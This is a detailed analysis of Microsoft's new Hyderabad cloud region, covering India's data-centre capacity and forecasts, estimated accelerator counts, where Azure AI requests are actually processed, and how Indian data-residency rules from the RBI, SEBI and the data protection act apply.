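Some writers go further and claim that nearly all of India's data leaves the country. Telecomlive's *Beyond tax holidays* cites an unattributed estimate that 90 to 95 percent of the data Indians generate "is stored or processed overseas".

The range may come from the same two numbers. If India creates 20 percent of the world's data and has room for only 1 to 2 percent, then 5 to 10 percent of its data fits at home and the other 90 to 95 percent must be abroad. Telecomlive's capacity figures, 1.2 to 1.7 GW out of more than 100 GW, give nearly the same result, although the article calls them 3 percent. This origin is a guess, but The Hans India's *India likely to handle AI-led disruption proactively* openly uses the same reasoning, inferring from India's 3 percent of data centres that most Indian data is abroad.

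The reasoning fails because it assumes that every gigabyte is stored in a data centre somewhere. Footage that a shop in Pune has deleted, for example, is not stored in Singapore or any other country. The calculation also assumes that a megawatt of data-centre capacity stores the same amount of data everywhere, but a hall full of AI chips may store much less than one full of hard drives.

The wording of the 90 to 95 percent claim is also loose, since a bank that keeps its records in Mumbai and sends a few of them to an AI model in Europe could count as processing data overseas. Sen claims more carefully that companies outside regulated fields such as banking and health store and process Indian data largely abroad. This is plausible, since most Indian companies use foreign clouds, but Sen gives no percentage, and the 90 to 95 percent figure has no sound basis.

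### Forecasts for 2030

Forecasters disagree widely about how fast India will build data centres. The table shows how much capacity India would have to add each year to get from 2 GW in September 2026 to each forecast by the end of 2030.

| Forecast for 2030 | Source | Needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| about 4 GW | Economic Survey, as reported by Business Today | 0.5 GW |
| 6 to 8 GW | Boston Consulting Group | 0.9 to 1.4 GW |
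| 7 to 7.5 GW | KPMG | 1.2 to 1.3 GW |
| about 8 GW | Economic Survey, citing S&P | 1.4 GW |
| 17 GW | Jefferies, as quoted by Sen | 3.5 GW |

India added about 0.4 GW in 2025. Reaching 4 GW would require building slightly faster than that, reaching 8 GW would require more than three times the pace, and meeting the forecast from the investment bank Jefferies would require about nine times. The Survey contains both the 4 GW and 8 GW figures, so a reader could cite it as official support for either a modest expansion or a very rapid one.

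The ministry's own model suggests that 8 GW is too high. It simulates how data centre companies compete for money, chips and electricity, with demand growing 24 percent a year in the basic case and 32 percent in a case with high Indian demand. At those rates, 1.4 GW in mid-2025 would grow to about 4.6 GW or 6.4 GW by the end of 2030. The ministry built the model to find bottlenecks and warns against reading it as a forecast. But in the simulations many companies cannot build as fast as demand grows, mainly because they are waiting for AI chips. Easier borrowing helps them at first, but then they also have to wait for chips.

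At the end of 2025, developers had 322 MW under construction and another 8.3 GW in the pipeline, according to Knight Frank. Some of the pipeline has permits and a promised power supply, but for the rest developers have little more than land. They would have to finish about three-quarters of the pipeline by 2030 for India to reach 8 GW. Power lines are a particular worry, because India completed 42 percent less new transmission than it had planned in the year to March 2025.

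India is more likely to have 4 to 6 GW in 2030 than 8 GW. It could have more if Reliance and Google quickly build the very large campuses they plan at Jamnagar and Visakhapatnam. KPMG expects the world to have 160 to 170 GW by then, so India could double or triple its capacity and still have only 2 to 4 percent of the total.

### Two versions of Chandok's forecast for 2035

Two news agencies reported different forecasts from Microsoft's launch on 21 September. IANS, in a story carried by Prokerala, reported that Chandok expects India to have 12 to 14 GW by 2035. The Press Trust of India (PTI), in a story carried by Rediff, reported 6 to 7 GW for the same year.

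Chandok probably meant the higher figure. Growing from 2 GW to 6 or 7 GW by 2035 would take only 13 to 15 percent a year, about half the rate of the past five years, and would leave India with less capacity in 2035 than KPMG expects in 2030. Such slow growth would be an odd prediction from someone who calls the shortage the opportunity of the decade. Chandok's remarks to Business Standard imply just under 7 GW in the early 2030s, so PTI may have given the wrong date, 2035, for that forecast.

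## How much AI computing the region adds

Microsoft has not published how much power the computers in its Hyderabad region can draw or how many AI chips it has installed there. Public evidence suggests that the region opened with an IT load of about 100 to 180 MW. That could power from 10,000 to more than 70,000 AI chips, depending mostly on how much of the power goes to AI, and the real number is probably much closer to 10,000. For comparison, India would need another 1.2 to 1.5 GW for its share of the world's computing to match its share of the world economy.

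### The size the state announced

The only official figures for the region's size come from the Telangana government. The 2022 plan was for three data centres, each with at least 100 MW of IT load, according to Telangana Today. In January 2023 the state raised this to six centres averaging 100 MW, which Microsoft would build in phases over 10 to 15 years. On that schedule, the full 600 MW would be ready between 2033 and 2038.

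The planned spending fits these figures. The state's original figure of Rs 15,000 crore, spread over 300 MW, is about $6.7 million per megawatt, close to Sen's average of $7 million without AI chips. The Tribune, reporting the 2023 announcement, gives Rs 16,000 crore for the first three centres and another Rs 16,000 crore for the three new ones, which is nearly the same cost per megawatt.

This makes 100 MW per centre believable, but it also suggests the state's figure included little or no money for AI chips. At about $30,000 each, 10,000 chips would cost $300 million. Microsoft is probably paying for any large number of them out of its newer pledges for India.

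If Microsoft had built at an even pace from January 2023, it would have built 140 to 220 MW by August 2026. But data centres rarely grow evenly, because a new campus has no working computers for two or three years and then gains a whole building at once.

### An upper limit

Rediff reports a state figure of just over 300 MW for all companies in Telangana, which limits how much Microsoft could account for. Baxtel's *Telangana Data Center Market* lists 112 MW for Amazon, 40 MW for the property company CapitaLand and 14.4 MW for Sify, an Indian data centre operator. That would leave about 134 MW for Microsoft and all other companies.

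Baxtel's figure for Microsoft is 177.6 MW, which would bring the four companies' total to 344 MW. The state could still call that "more than 300 MW", so 180 MW is a reasonable upper limit, though not a firm one. Baxtel is a commercial directory that doesn't explain its power figures. Its Telangana page also gives a total of five Microsoft sites but lists four as operating, one as under construction and two as planned, presumably because some sites appear in more than one category.

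The lower figure of 100 MW is based on the size of the buildings. Baxtel's total averages 44 MW per operating site, and DC Hub's *Microsoft Mekaguda India* gives 40 MW for the unfinished site at Mekaguda. DC Hub is a weak source, since it counts only 40 MW in the whole Hyderabad market. But if both figures are roughly right, the state's "100 MW data centre" is a campus that will eventually have two or three buildings. One building at Chandanvelly and the leased one at Elikatta would then provide about 90 MW.

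Two much larger numbers are misleading. W.Media's *Telangana reveals plans to build a 1,500-acre data center city* (2026) cites a market research estimate of 859 MW of IT load in Hyderabad in 2025. This is inconsistent with KPMG's figures, which put about 90 percent of India's 1.9 GW of capacity in Bengaluru, Chennai, Delhi and Mumbai. That leaves about 190 MW for Hyderabad, Pune and many smaller cities combined. The Next Web lists "1,000+ MW renewable power" in its summary of the Hyderabad opening, but this is the wind and solar power that Microsoft has contracted across India.

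### What the power connections show

Records of the region's electricity supply are more useful for understanding its later growth than its opening. The Central Electricity Authority's *Induced Voltage (IV) calculation in respect of PTCC proposal* (2024) describes Microsoft's plan to build its own substation at Chandanvelly, with a 1.8 km underground link to the state's existing substation. The authority was checking whether the cables could cause dangerous voltages in nearby telephone lines, so it did not need to record how much power Microsoft had requested.

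The voltage allows a rough calculation. The link has two circuits at 220 kilovolts, and a circuit of this kind might carry 600 amperes:

√3 × 220 kV × 600 A ≈ 229 MVA.

For a data centre, a megavolt-ampere (MVA) is roughly a megawatt. One circuit could therefore power 100 MW of computers and their cooling, with the other circuit in reserve. The cables could support any figure from 100 to 180 MW, so they don't help narrow the range. The authority's document also lists a current of 28,000 amperes, but that is the surge during a short circuit, not the current in normal use.

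The state's transmission company, TGTRANSCO, expects much higher demand in the area. Its *Chandanvally System Improvement Scheme* (2026) forecasts a load of about 820 MW at the existing Chandanvelly substation, which serves Amazon, Microsoft, the manufacturer Welspun and others. In January 2026 TGTRANSCO approved a larger substation nearby with three 500 MVA transformers, two of which could carry the 820 MW if the third failed. The forecast covers all customers' loads, including cooling and factories, so the share from Microsoft's computers is unknown.

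On the same day, TGTRANSCO approved a second substation of the same size at Shadnagar. TGTRANSCO's *Construction of 400/220kV Shadnagar GIS at Ranga Reddy District* (2026) cites growth in the industrial areas near Elikatta and Mekaguda and the need to connect power from a renewable energy zone. *Regarding the power demand of operational and upcoming data centres in India* (2025), a written answer to parliament from India's Ministry of Power, lists 22 planned loads. Shadnagar's is the largest, at 1,500 MW by the financial year 2031-32.

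The ministry did not name the companies behind the 1,500 MW. Microsoft's six planned centres, some of which are not at Shadnagar, would together need about 960 MW with cooling, using Sen's ratio of 1.6 watts of site power per watt of computing. So either other companies also plan to build at Shadnagar or Microsoft's plans have grown since 2023. The power is for the early 2030s, and little of it can have been available to the region in August 2026.

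### From megawatts to accelerators

Converting power into a number of accelerators takes one formula:

accelerators = IT load × share used for AI ÷ power per accelerator.

The power per accelerator has to include its share of the power used by the server and network. Nvidia rates its standard server with eight H100 chips at up to 10.2 kW, or just under 1.3 kW per chip. Sen's rule of thumb, 71,000 H100s per 100 MW, works out to 1.4 kW per chip, which leaves about 10 percent for network switches and storage. Nvidia's newer GB200 racks hold 72 chips and draw roughly 120 to 130 kW. With the same allowance, each of these chips needs about 2 kW.

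Microsoft has not published the share of the region's power used for AI, so it has to be assumed. A region that mostly runs databases, websites and office software might use 20 percent of its power for AI, and one built mainly for AI might use 60 percent. Knight Frank's figure of 78 percent is not used here because it covers only new leases.

With 100 MW, a 20 percent share and newer chips, the formula gives

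100,000 kW × 0.2 ÷ 2 kW = 10,000 accelerators.

With 180 MW, a 60 percent share and H100s, it gives

180,000 kW × 0.6 ÷ 1.4 kW ≈ 77,000 accelerators.

| Case | IT load | Share for AI | Power for AI | Number of H100s | Number of newer chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, August 2026 | 100 MW | 20% | 20 MW | 14,000 | 10,000 |
| High, August 2026 | 180 MW | 60% | 108 MW | 77,000 | 54,000 |
| First three centres complete | 300 MW | 60% | 180 MW | 129,000 | 90,000 |

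In each case, the same power can run fewer of the newer chips than H100s, but each newer chip does more than twice as many calculations per second, so the total computing is greater.

The number of accelerators will probably be near the low case. HDFC Bank wants the region as a backup for its existing systems, most of which need ordinary servers. In the high case, the chips alone would cost more than $2 billion, about half the yearly average of Microsoft's $17.5 billion pledge for all of India. The formula also gives the number of chips the site could power, and Microsoft may fill its halls gradually. The region seems most likely to open with 10,000 to 30,000 accelerators, though one large AI customer could change that quickly.

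### Which chips are available

Microsoft's launch announcement does not name any type of accelerator. It quotes HDFC Bank's Atish Bhanushali mentioning "access to the latest compute capabilities", and Business Standard reported that Puneet Chandok said Microsoft's Indian regions had "AI-capable hardware". Both descriptions would fit a few hundred small accelerators as well as tens of thousands of large ones.

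Customers need different types of AI hardware. Training a large model requires many powerful chips on a very fast network, while a small model for a call centre can run on a cheaper chip in a single server. Azure rents out this hardware as different kinds of virtual machine, and a new kind reaches some regions before others. Microsoft first offered its NCv6 machines, a recent line with Nvidia graphics processors, in the western United States. It then added Southeast Asia, its region in Singapore, and scheduled other regions for the third quarter of 2026.

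An Indian company should check Azure's list of machine types for Hyderabad before planning to use a particular chip. It also has to check its quota, the maximum that Microsoft lets an account rent in a region, because the quota for a listed machine type can be zero.

### What the accelerators could do

Inference, or running a trained model to answer requests, is the more natural use for the region. The Chinese company DeepSeek disclosed in early 2025 that about 1,800 of its Nvidia H800 chips, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, produced 168 billion tokens (the word fragments that AI models read and write) in a day. That is about 93 million tokens per chip.

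At the same rate, the 14,000 H100s of the low case could generate 1.3 trillion tokens a day. If a typical answer is 500 tokens long, this is 2.6 billion answers a day, or two to three for every internet subscription in India. The real number could be several times lower, because DeepSeek had tuned its software closely to its chips and a larger model would be slower, but the region could still handle a great deal of ordinary chatbot use.

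AI agents use up this capacity much faster than chatbots do. An agent that works for hours on a piece of software may write a million tokens, the length of 2,000 chatbot answers. The same 14,000 chips could complete about 1.3 million such tasks a day, which is not many for a country with millions of programmers. Whether Hyderabad has enough AI computing for Indian companies therefore depends heavily on how fast they move from chatbots to agents.

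For training, suppose a developer needs 10^26 arithmetic operations, the level above which a 2023 US executive order required companies to report a model. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second in theory and perhaps 40 percent of that in practice. The time needed is

10^26 ÷ (14,000 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 18 million seconds, or about seven months.

With the 77,000 H100s of the high case, it would take between five and six weeks. Both results assume that Microsoft gives one customer every accelerator in the region and connects them all in one fast network, which is very unlikely because the region has three separate zones and many customers. More realistically, an Indian company could train a model that needs a hundredth as many operations in about two weeks on 2,000 H100s.

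The largest training sites are much bigger than Hyderabad. The developer Crusoe designed the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI, for about 1.2 GW. If a fifth of that goes to cooling and losses, that leaves 960 MW for the computers, nine times the AI power in Hyderabad's high case and 48 times that in the low case. Microsoft also puts its biggest training clusters elsewhere. In September 2025 it announced that its Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin would connect hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips. Hyderabad can run frontier models and train smaller ones, but a leading company would not develop its next flagship model there.

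### The effect on India's share

The region makes a small difference to India's share of the world's data centre capacity. Before the opening it was 2.0 percent, taking KPMG's 1.9 GW for India and the midpoint of its world total, 95 GW. With another 100 MW the share is

(1.9 + 0.1) ÷ (95 + 0.1) = 2.1 percent.

At 300 MW, the figure is 2.3 percent. The effect on the shortfall of 1.2 to 1.5 GW is proportionally larger, since 100 MW is about 7 to 8 percent of the shortfall and 300 MW is 20 to 25 percent.

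KPMG's forecast for 2030 implies that the world will add about 15 GW a year, so India must add roughly 300 MW a year to keep its 2 percent share. Microsoft's first three centres, when complete, will provide about one year of that increase.

### Who gets to use it

Indian customers do not get priority for the region's computers. A company in Kenya or Japan with an Azure account can generally rent machines in any region open to all customers, if Microsoft has them available and the company has the quota. Microsoft's plans for a hub and India's tax holiday both encourage foreign use, so some of the region's capacity will count as Indian computing in the statistics without helping Indian users.

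Microsoft could reserve capacity. It already restricts some Azure regions to particular uses, such as backup for customers in the same country. A large Indian customer can also protect itself by paying to reserve machines, though this is expensive for a start-up that needs accelerators only occasionally.

Sharing does less harm when customers are busy at different times. At 2 a.m. in Hyderabad, it is late evening in western Europe and afternoon in New York, so accelerators that Indian companies are not using could serve people there. But customers in Bangladesh or Sri Lanka work almost the same hours as Indians and would compete with them for accelerators.

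How much this matters depends on whether Microsoft is short of computing capacity elsewhere. In October 2025 its finance chief, Amy Hood, told investors that the company expected demand to exceed capacity until at least the end of June 2026. She made that forecast five weeks before Hyderabad opened, so it doesn't show whether the shortage continued. Hyderabad itself seems to have had spare capacity at first. In the launch press release, HDFC Bank praised its "ample capacity", and Chandok said, "We are not investing in infrastructure to keep up with demand." But a press release is weak evidence. And if accelerators are scarce in other regions, Microsoft has a strong incentive to use spare ones in Hyderabad for foreign work.

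### Other large projects in India

Amazon is the closest comparison, because its Hyderabad region has been open since late 2022. India Smart Grid Forum's *Powering India's Mega AI Campuses* (2026), a presentation from an electricity industry body, lists a $7 billion investment for Amazon's region. Baxtel estimates that Amazon has 112 MW across seven working sites, with two more under construction. Baxtel's estimates for the two companies suggest that Microsoft opened with more capacity in Telangana than Amazon had built in almost four years, but they are too rough to be sure, since 112 MW falls within the range for Microsoft.

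Google's planned project in Visakhapatnam, in neighbouring Andhra Pradesh, is much larger. Google first announced 1 GW there, according to The News Minute's *Vizag Google Adani AI data centre*. Two companies owned by Adani Infra received the environmental clearances on 18 April 2026, according to Human Rights Forum's *Suspend Environmental Clearances to Hyperscale Data Parks*. The state's chief minister has since celebrated the laying of the foundation stone. E.A.S. Sarma, a former top official in the national energy ministry, has asked the government to revoke the clearances, according to The Free Press Journal's *How can Andhra provide millions of gallons a day*. Even without a delay, a site at this stage is years away from having 1 GW of working computers.

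Reliance, Mukesh Ambani's conglomerate, is building data centres at Jamnagar in Gujarat. In February 2026 Ambani promised several gigawatts of capacity there over time, with the first 120 MW due in the second half of the year. That first stage would be about the size of Microsoft's region at its opening. Reliance also plans a 1.5 GW cluster in Visakhapatnam, according to Mongabay-India's *India bets on data centres even as water, energy use concerns mount* (2026).

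Under the government's IndiaAI Mission, private companies offer accelerators in their own data centres through a government portal, and the government pays part of the price for approved start-ups, universities and researchers. The mission does not build a large data centre itself. By late 2025 the companies had signed up about 38,000 chips, and in February 2026 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced 20,000 more.

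At 1.4 kW each, the pool's 38,000 chips would need about 53 MW, though the real figure is probably lower because some of them are smaller than the H100. The pool has more accelerators than the low case for Hyderabad and about half as many as the high case. Unlike Microsoft's region, it reserves computing for Indian users at a subsidised price. But the chips that companies have signed up are not always available to researchers today, and a start-up that needs 2,000 connected accelerators gains little from chips scattered across several providers.

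The table separates what is working from what companies have promised.

| Project | Working capacity | Promised | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Hyderabad | 100 to 180 MW (estimate) | 600 MW by 2033 to 2038 | open since August 2026 |
| Amazon, Hyderabad | 112 MW (Baxtel) | $7 billion investment | open since late 2022, still expanding |
| L&T and Nvidia, Chennai and Mumbai | 70 MW completed by June 2026 | gigawatt scale | first stages complete |
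| Google, Visakhapatnam | none | 1 GW | construction starting in 2026 |
| Reliance, Jamnagar | not confirmed | several GW, starting with 120 MW | under construction |
| Reliance, Visakhapatnam | none | 1.5 GW | planned |
| IndiaAI pool, many sites | up to 53 MW (38,000 chips) | 20,000 more chips | in use through a portal |

Promised capacity counts for much less than working capacity. W.Media reports that companies have signed memorandums for 11 GW in Telangana. That is nearly five times the capacity they are operating and developing there combined. A memorandum costs a company almost nothing to sign and usually doesn't oblige it to build. Microsoft's region is small compared with these announcements, but customers can already rent its machines.

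## Whether data and AI requests stay in India

A company can keep all its records in Hyderabad and still have its AI requests processed in Sweden or Japan. Separate settings control where Microsoft stores data and where it processes requests, and choosing Hyderabad controls only storage. In September 2026, customers could keep requests to OpenAI's models inside India only by using older models, and there was no good evidence that any of those ran wholly inside Hyderabad. Sending requests abroad is often legal, because most Indian rules concern storage. The main exception is the securities regulator's rule on cloud computing.

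### Stored data and data in use

Data at rest is data stored on a disk, such as a scanned insurance claim in Hyderabad. Suppose the insurer asks an AI model to summarise the claim. The insurer's software reads the file, encrypts a copy and sends it to an internet address at Microsoft, called an endpoint. Microsoft passes the copy to a server with accelerators. The server decrypts the copy, holds it in memory for a few seconds while the model writes a summary, and sends the summary back. The original stays on its disk in Hyderabad, but the server holding the readable copy may be in another country.

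"Data residency" can mean storage alone or both storage and processing. In Microsoft's (2026) launch announcement, Mudit Mehrish of the lender Bajaj Finance credits the region with "enhancing data residency". That is fair for the lender's stored records, but whether it is also true of its AI requests depends on how the lender sets up its models.

### How Microsoft decides where a model runs

Azure customers use models from OpenAI and other developers through Microsoft Foundry. A customer normally begins by creating a deployment, which fixes the model, the region of the endpoint and the deployment type. The deployment type determines where Microsoft processes requests and how the customer pays, according to Microsoft's June 2026 guide.

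With a global deployment, Microsoft can process a request in any Azure region in the world that runs the model. The region a customer picks only determines where the endpoint is, so an employee who sees "South India" on the screen may wrongly conclude that the model runs in Chennai. A data zone deployment limits processing to a group of countries, and a regional deployment limits it to one region or one country.

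For each of these, the customer can pay per token or reserve capacity. Paying per token suits irregular use, but the service may slow down when many customers are busy. Reserved capacity gives steadier response times, but the customer pays for a fixed amount of processing even if some goes unused. Microsoft also offers batch processing at half price for work that can wait about 24 hours. This could appeal to a bank with a million old files to sort, but in June the only batch option for Indian customers was global.

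Microsoft recommends global deployments as a common starting point. They have the highest usage limits and get new models first, because Microsoft can use spare accelerators wherever it has them. They don't replace a backup, because if the region with the endpoint fails, requests sent there fail even if the servers that would have processed them are working.

Microsoft has loosened its wording for regional deployments, according to *If You Pick Azure's Data Zone, How Much Actually Stays in Japan?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a Japanese software vendor's column that quotes Microsoft's documentation. In June, Microsoft described these deployments as processing data in a single region. By September, it promised to keep processing within the customer's "geography" and reserved the right to move requests between regions there. Under the September wording, Microsoft could use Pune or Chennai to process a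 request sent to a regional deployment in Hyderabad.

Microsoft has also been inconsistent about what it means by a geography. When it introduced data zones in 2024, it promised to keep stored data in the region the customer had chosen. In its June 2026 model tables, it promised only to keep the data in the chosen geography, and gave Asia Pacific as an example of one. On Microsoft's support forum, Mohan (2025) asked in *Where does my data processed in Standard Type deployment* whether requests from an Indian account are processed in India. One moderator replied that the data would remain in India, while another listed Asia Pacific as a geography.

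The narrower reading, that the geography is India, is very likely correct. Microsoft lists Japan as a separate geography in its list of regions, as Hamamoto points out, and does the same for India. If the geography were Asia Pacific, a regional deployment would give an Indian customer no more protection than a data zone covering all of Asia Pacific. A bank should still make sure its contract names India.

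### The Asia-Pacific data zone

Until July 2026 Microsoft had data zones only for the United States and the European Union, so an Indian customer who wanted a model not available regionally had to use a global deployment. On 9 July Microsoft opened an Asia-Pacific zone and released OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. It promised customers that they could run such models while keeping processing "within the Asia-Pacific regions".

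The Asia Pacific zone allows processing in Sydney, for example, but not in Virginia. Microsoft's documentation defines the zone as "any Asia Pacific nation", according to Hamamoto, and does not list the countries. The American zone covers a single country and the European one has a legal boundary, so both are easier to check. Microsoft also reserves the right to add regions without notice. The wording would permit processing in Hong Kong, where Microsoft has a region, though nothing suggests the zone uses it.

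On 6 September, customers could create deployments for the zone in Chennai, Tokyo, Seoul, Singapore and the Australian state of New South Wales, but not in Hyderabad. The endpoint is in the location the customer chooses, but Microsoft may process the requests elsewhere in the zone.

The new zone is an improvement for a company that mainly wants to keep data out of the United States or Europe, but it doesn't help one that has to keep processing in India.

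### Which models can run inside India

Customers who restrict where models may run have far fewer to choose from. In Microsoft's June tables, Chennai was the only Indian region for OpenAI's models. That region offered 47 model versions on a global pay-per-token deployment, but only five on a regional one. Two of the five, GPT-4.1 mini and a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, could write answers. Two others turned text into numbers for search, and the last, Whisper, transcribed speech.

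Reserved capacity gave a better choice, with ten versions up to GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025.

The table combines the June tables with later announcements. The data zone entries describe the Asia-Pacific zone as a whole, and some models may not be available from Chennai.

| Deployment type | Where Microsoft may process a request | Newest model, paying per token | Newest model, with reserved capacity |
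|---|---|---|---|
| Global | any Azure region with the model | GPT-5.6 | GPT-5.6 |
| Data zone | any Asia-Pacific nation | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.2 |
| Regional, in Chennai | India | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-5.1 |

Microsoft released GPT-5.6 for global and data zone deployments only, so at first no customer could run it regionally, in India or elsewhere. But in June customers in Britain, Japan and Australia could already reserve regional capacity for GPT-5.4, two releases ahead of the newest model in Chennai. Between June and September Microsoft added GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 mini to the regional models that customers could reserve in Tokyo, going by its June tables and Hamamoto's count. It may have added models in Chennai too, so the Indian entries could be out of date.

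Amazon has gone further by letting Indian customers of Bedrock, its counterpart to Foundry, use GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna with all processing inside India from 18 August 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports OpenAI models in India* (2026). Amazon sends each request to Mumbai or Hyderabad, depending on which has capacity. The arrangement leaves out Sol, and neither Amazon nor OpenAI has publicly explained why, according to eWeek's *AWS Adds GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna to Amazon Bedrock in India*.

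That offer came twelve days after Microsoft opened its Hyderabad region. It shows that OpenAI was willing to let a cloud company run recent models entirely in India, so Microsoft's gap probably had more to do with its own capacity or priorities. The offer also weakens Microsoft's claim that the new region gives Indian companies a special advantage in AI.

Other developers' models can have fewer deployment options. In March 2026, Microsoft offered Anthropic's Claude models on Foundry only through global deployments, so Indian customers could not keep their Claude requests in India.

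A company that needs its requests processed only in Hyderabad can rent a virtual machine with accelerators there and run an open-weight model, one whose developer lets others download and run it. The company then knows which region is processing its requests, but it has to install updates, handle busy periods and pay for the machine even when it is idle. This works only if Microsoft has suitable machines in Hyderabad and gives the company enough quota.

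### What was ready at the launch

In its launch announcement, Microsoft promised the full range of services only "over time". But the next day, Entrepreneur India's *Microsoft Launches Fourth Datacenter Region in Hyderabad* (2026) reported that Foundry, Azure OpenAI and Copilot Studio, a tool for building AI assistants, were available "through the new region". It also reported that these services let organisations keep data within India.

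Both accounts could be true if "through" means only that software in Hyderabad can call these services. That software can call an endpoint in Chennai, and Microsoft can process the request in a third location. On this reading, the report is not evidence that the models run on accelerators in Hyderabad.

Microsoft's lists support this cautious reading, although most are too old to confirm it. In May, customers could create Foundry projects in Pune and Chennai, but Hyderabad had not opened yet. The September list for the Asia-Pacific zone is better evidence because it came a month after the opening and omitted Hyderabad. Entrepreneur India's article also differs from Microsoft's announcement on other points. For example, only Adani Group and HDFC Bank appear in both lists of early customers, and the article dates the $17.5 billion pledge to 2026 instead of December 2025.

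Business Standard reported that Puneet Chandok described the Indian regions as "AI-enabled", but this does not show whether AI requests stay in India, because a region can have the hardware without offering OpenAI's models. To find out, a customer would need to check Microsoft's current tables for the specific model, deployment type and region.

### Microsoft 365 Copilot

Most office workers use AI through a finished product and never see a deployment type. When an employee asks Microsoft 365 Copilot to summarise a contract, the software finds the contract and sends the relevant text to a model Microsoft has chosen. The employer's Foundry settings do not control where the model processes that text.

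On 5 November 2025, Microsoft promised that customers in India, Australia, Britain and Japan could choose in-country processing for Copilot by the end of that year, according to Rediff's *Microsoft To Offer In-Country Data Processing For Copilot* (2025). Hyderabad opened nine months after the announcement, so Microsoft must have planned to use its older Indian regions, at least at first.

An announcement like this does not show that Microsoft met its deadline, and an option protects only customers who switch it on. The promise also applied to normal operations and OpenAI's models, so a Copilot feature that uses another company's model may work differently. An Indian employer needs written confirmation that covers its own account and the features its staff use.

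Copilot Studio is a separate product with its own arrangements. In March 2026 Microsoft listed GPT-4.1 mini as running within India for prompts that customers build in Copilot Studio, while customers in Japan and Canada had to use a model in another region. Foundry customers could use the same small model in Chennai.

### What Indian rules require

The strictest well-known storage rule comes from the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank. Its circular of 6 April 2018, *Storage of Payment System Data*, requires payment companies to keep all their payment data "in a system only in India". It gave them six months to comply. If part of a payment takes place outside India, they may also keep a copy of the data abroad.

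In a June 2019 FAQ, the RBI confirmed that the rule places "no bar on processing of payment transactions outside India". A company that processes payments abroad must delete the foreign copy and bring the data back within one business day or 24 hours, whichever is earlier. The RBI also confirmed that the rule covers banks. In 2021, the RBI stopped American Express, Diners Club and Mastercard from taking on new domestic customers until they complied with the rule.

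The RBI's digital lending directions of 8 May 2025 set similar rules for loans made through apps and websites. Lenders must store the data in India, and if they process it abroad, they must delete it there within 24 hours.

Its directions on outsourcing IT, issued on 10 April 2023 and effective from 1 October that year, cover a much wider range of work. They impose no general duty to store or process data in India, but contracts must provide for Indian storage where another rule requires it. A bank that uses a provider abroad must also monitor political and legal conditions in the country concerned, and ensure that it and the RBI can still inspect the provider and access the records. These duties are difficult to meet with a global deployment, because the bank cannot assess conditions in a country if it does not know where its data will be processed.

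The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), which regulates brokers, mutual funds and stock exchanges, has a stricter rule. Its cloud framework of 6 March 2023 requires their data to "reside/be processed within the legal boundaries of India". SEBI wants to be sure it can search and seize records. The framework also requires data centres with government-recognised security audits, so a broker has to check that Microsoft's audits cover the new buildings in Hyderabad. In December 2024 SEBI put the data-location clause of a later cybersecurity framework on hold. This may mean its position is softening, but the cloud framework is a separate rule.

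The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, which became law in August 2023, covers personal data in every industry. It allows transfers abroad by default but lets the government "restrict the transfer of personal data" to countries it names. The government issued detailed rules in November 2025 and gave companies 18 months to comply with most of them, which is the May 2027 deadline Chandok mentioned. The rules also let the government require organizations that handle large amounts of personal data or sensitive data to keep specified kinds of personal data in India.

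| Rule | Must the data be stored in India? | Must it be processed in India? |
|---|---|---|
| RBI on payment data, 2018 | yes | no, but foreign copies must go within a day |
| RBI on digital lending, 2025 | yes | no, but foreign copies must go within a day |
| RBI on outsourcing IT, 2023 | only if another rule requires it | no |
| SEBI on cloud services, 2023 | yes | yes |
| Data protection act, from May 2027 | no, unless the government orders it | no, unless the government orders it |

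A company could meet the storage rules with Microsoft's other Indian regions before Hyderabad opened, so the new region mainly improves disaster recovery for a bank.

### A loan file under each arrangement

Suppose a bank keeps its loan records in Hyderabad and wants a model to check whether an applicant's income supports the loan. The 30-page file includes an application made through the bank's app and six months of account statements. The statements list the applicant's card and mobile payments, so the bank treats the statements as payment data. The bank's Foundry endpoint is in Chennai.

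The bank first tries GPT-5.6 Sol on a global deployment. Its software copies the file from the disk in Hyderabad and sends it to Chennai in encrypted form. Microsoft finds a free server in Sweden and forwards the request there. The server reads the file, writes its assessment and returns it through Chennai to Hyderabad, where the bank stores it. If the file comes to 20,000 tokens and the answer to 1,000, the bank pays about 13 US cents at the July list price:

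20,000 × $5 per million + 1,000 × $30 per million = $0.10 + $0.03 = $0.13.

This probably satisfies the RBI's rules on payment data and digital lending, even though a server in Sweden has processed the whole file. Both rules permit processing abroad, and the text stays in the server's memory only briefly. Compliance depends on Microsoft leaving no lasting copy in Sweden. Microsoft may keep some requests to check for abuse, but Hamamoto says it promises to store these in the customer's geography. If "geography" meant Asia Pacific and Microsoft kept the copy in Singapore for a week, the bank would break both rules.

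The outsourcing directions are harder to satisfy because the bank would have to explain to the RBI how it monitors conditions in every country where Microsoft might process the file.

With a data zone deployment, the file follows the same route to Chennai, but Microsoft then forwards it to a server abroad, such as one in Seoul. The bank has fewer countries to assess than with a global deployment, and can still use GPT-5.6 Sol if Microsoft offers it from Chennai. The legal position is otherwise the same, because no Indian rule gives special treatment to Asia-Pacific countries. If the Indian government later restricted transfers to one country in the zone, the bank would have to stop using the zone unless Microsoft could guarantee not to send its data there.

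With a regional deployment, Microsoft processes the file in Chennai or elsewhere in India. This meets the location requirements of all five rules, but the bank can only use GPT-4.1 mini or GPT-4o if it pays per token, or GPT-5.1 if it reserves capacity. An older model may be good enough for a routine salary check, but it might produce a noticeably worse analysis of a company with 40 subsidiaries.

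SEBI's rule would not normally apply to the bank's loan file. But if the bank's brokerage arm sent a client's trading records to the same model, whether it broke the law would depend on which deployment it used.

| Deployment type | Loan file: RBI rules on storage | Loan file: RBI outsourcing rules | Brokerage records: SEBI rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | met if no copy stays abroad | hard to meet | broken if Microsoft processes them abroad |
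| Asia-Pacific data zone | met if no copy stays abroad | hard to meet, with fewer countries to assess | broken if Microsoft processes them abroad |
| Regional, in India | met if stored copies stay in India | easier to meet | location requirement met |

A bank that needs both a newer model and processing in India could instead send the file to GPT-5.6 Terra on Amazon's service. The file would stay in India, but the bank would have to supervise a second provider and check where Amazon's logs go, since they can contain the text of the request.

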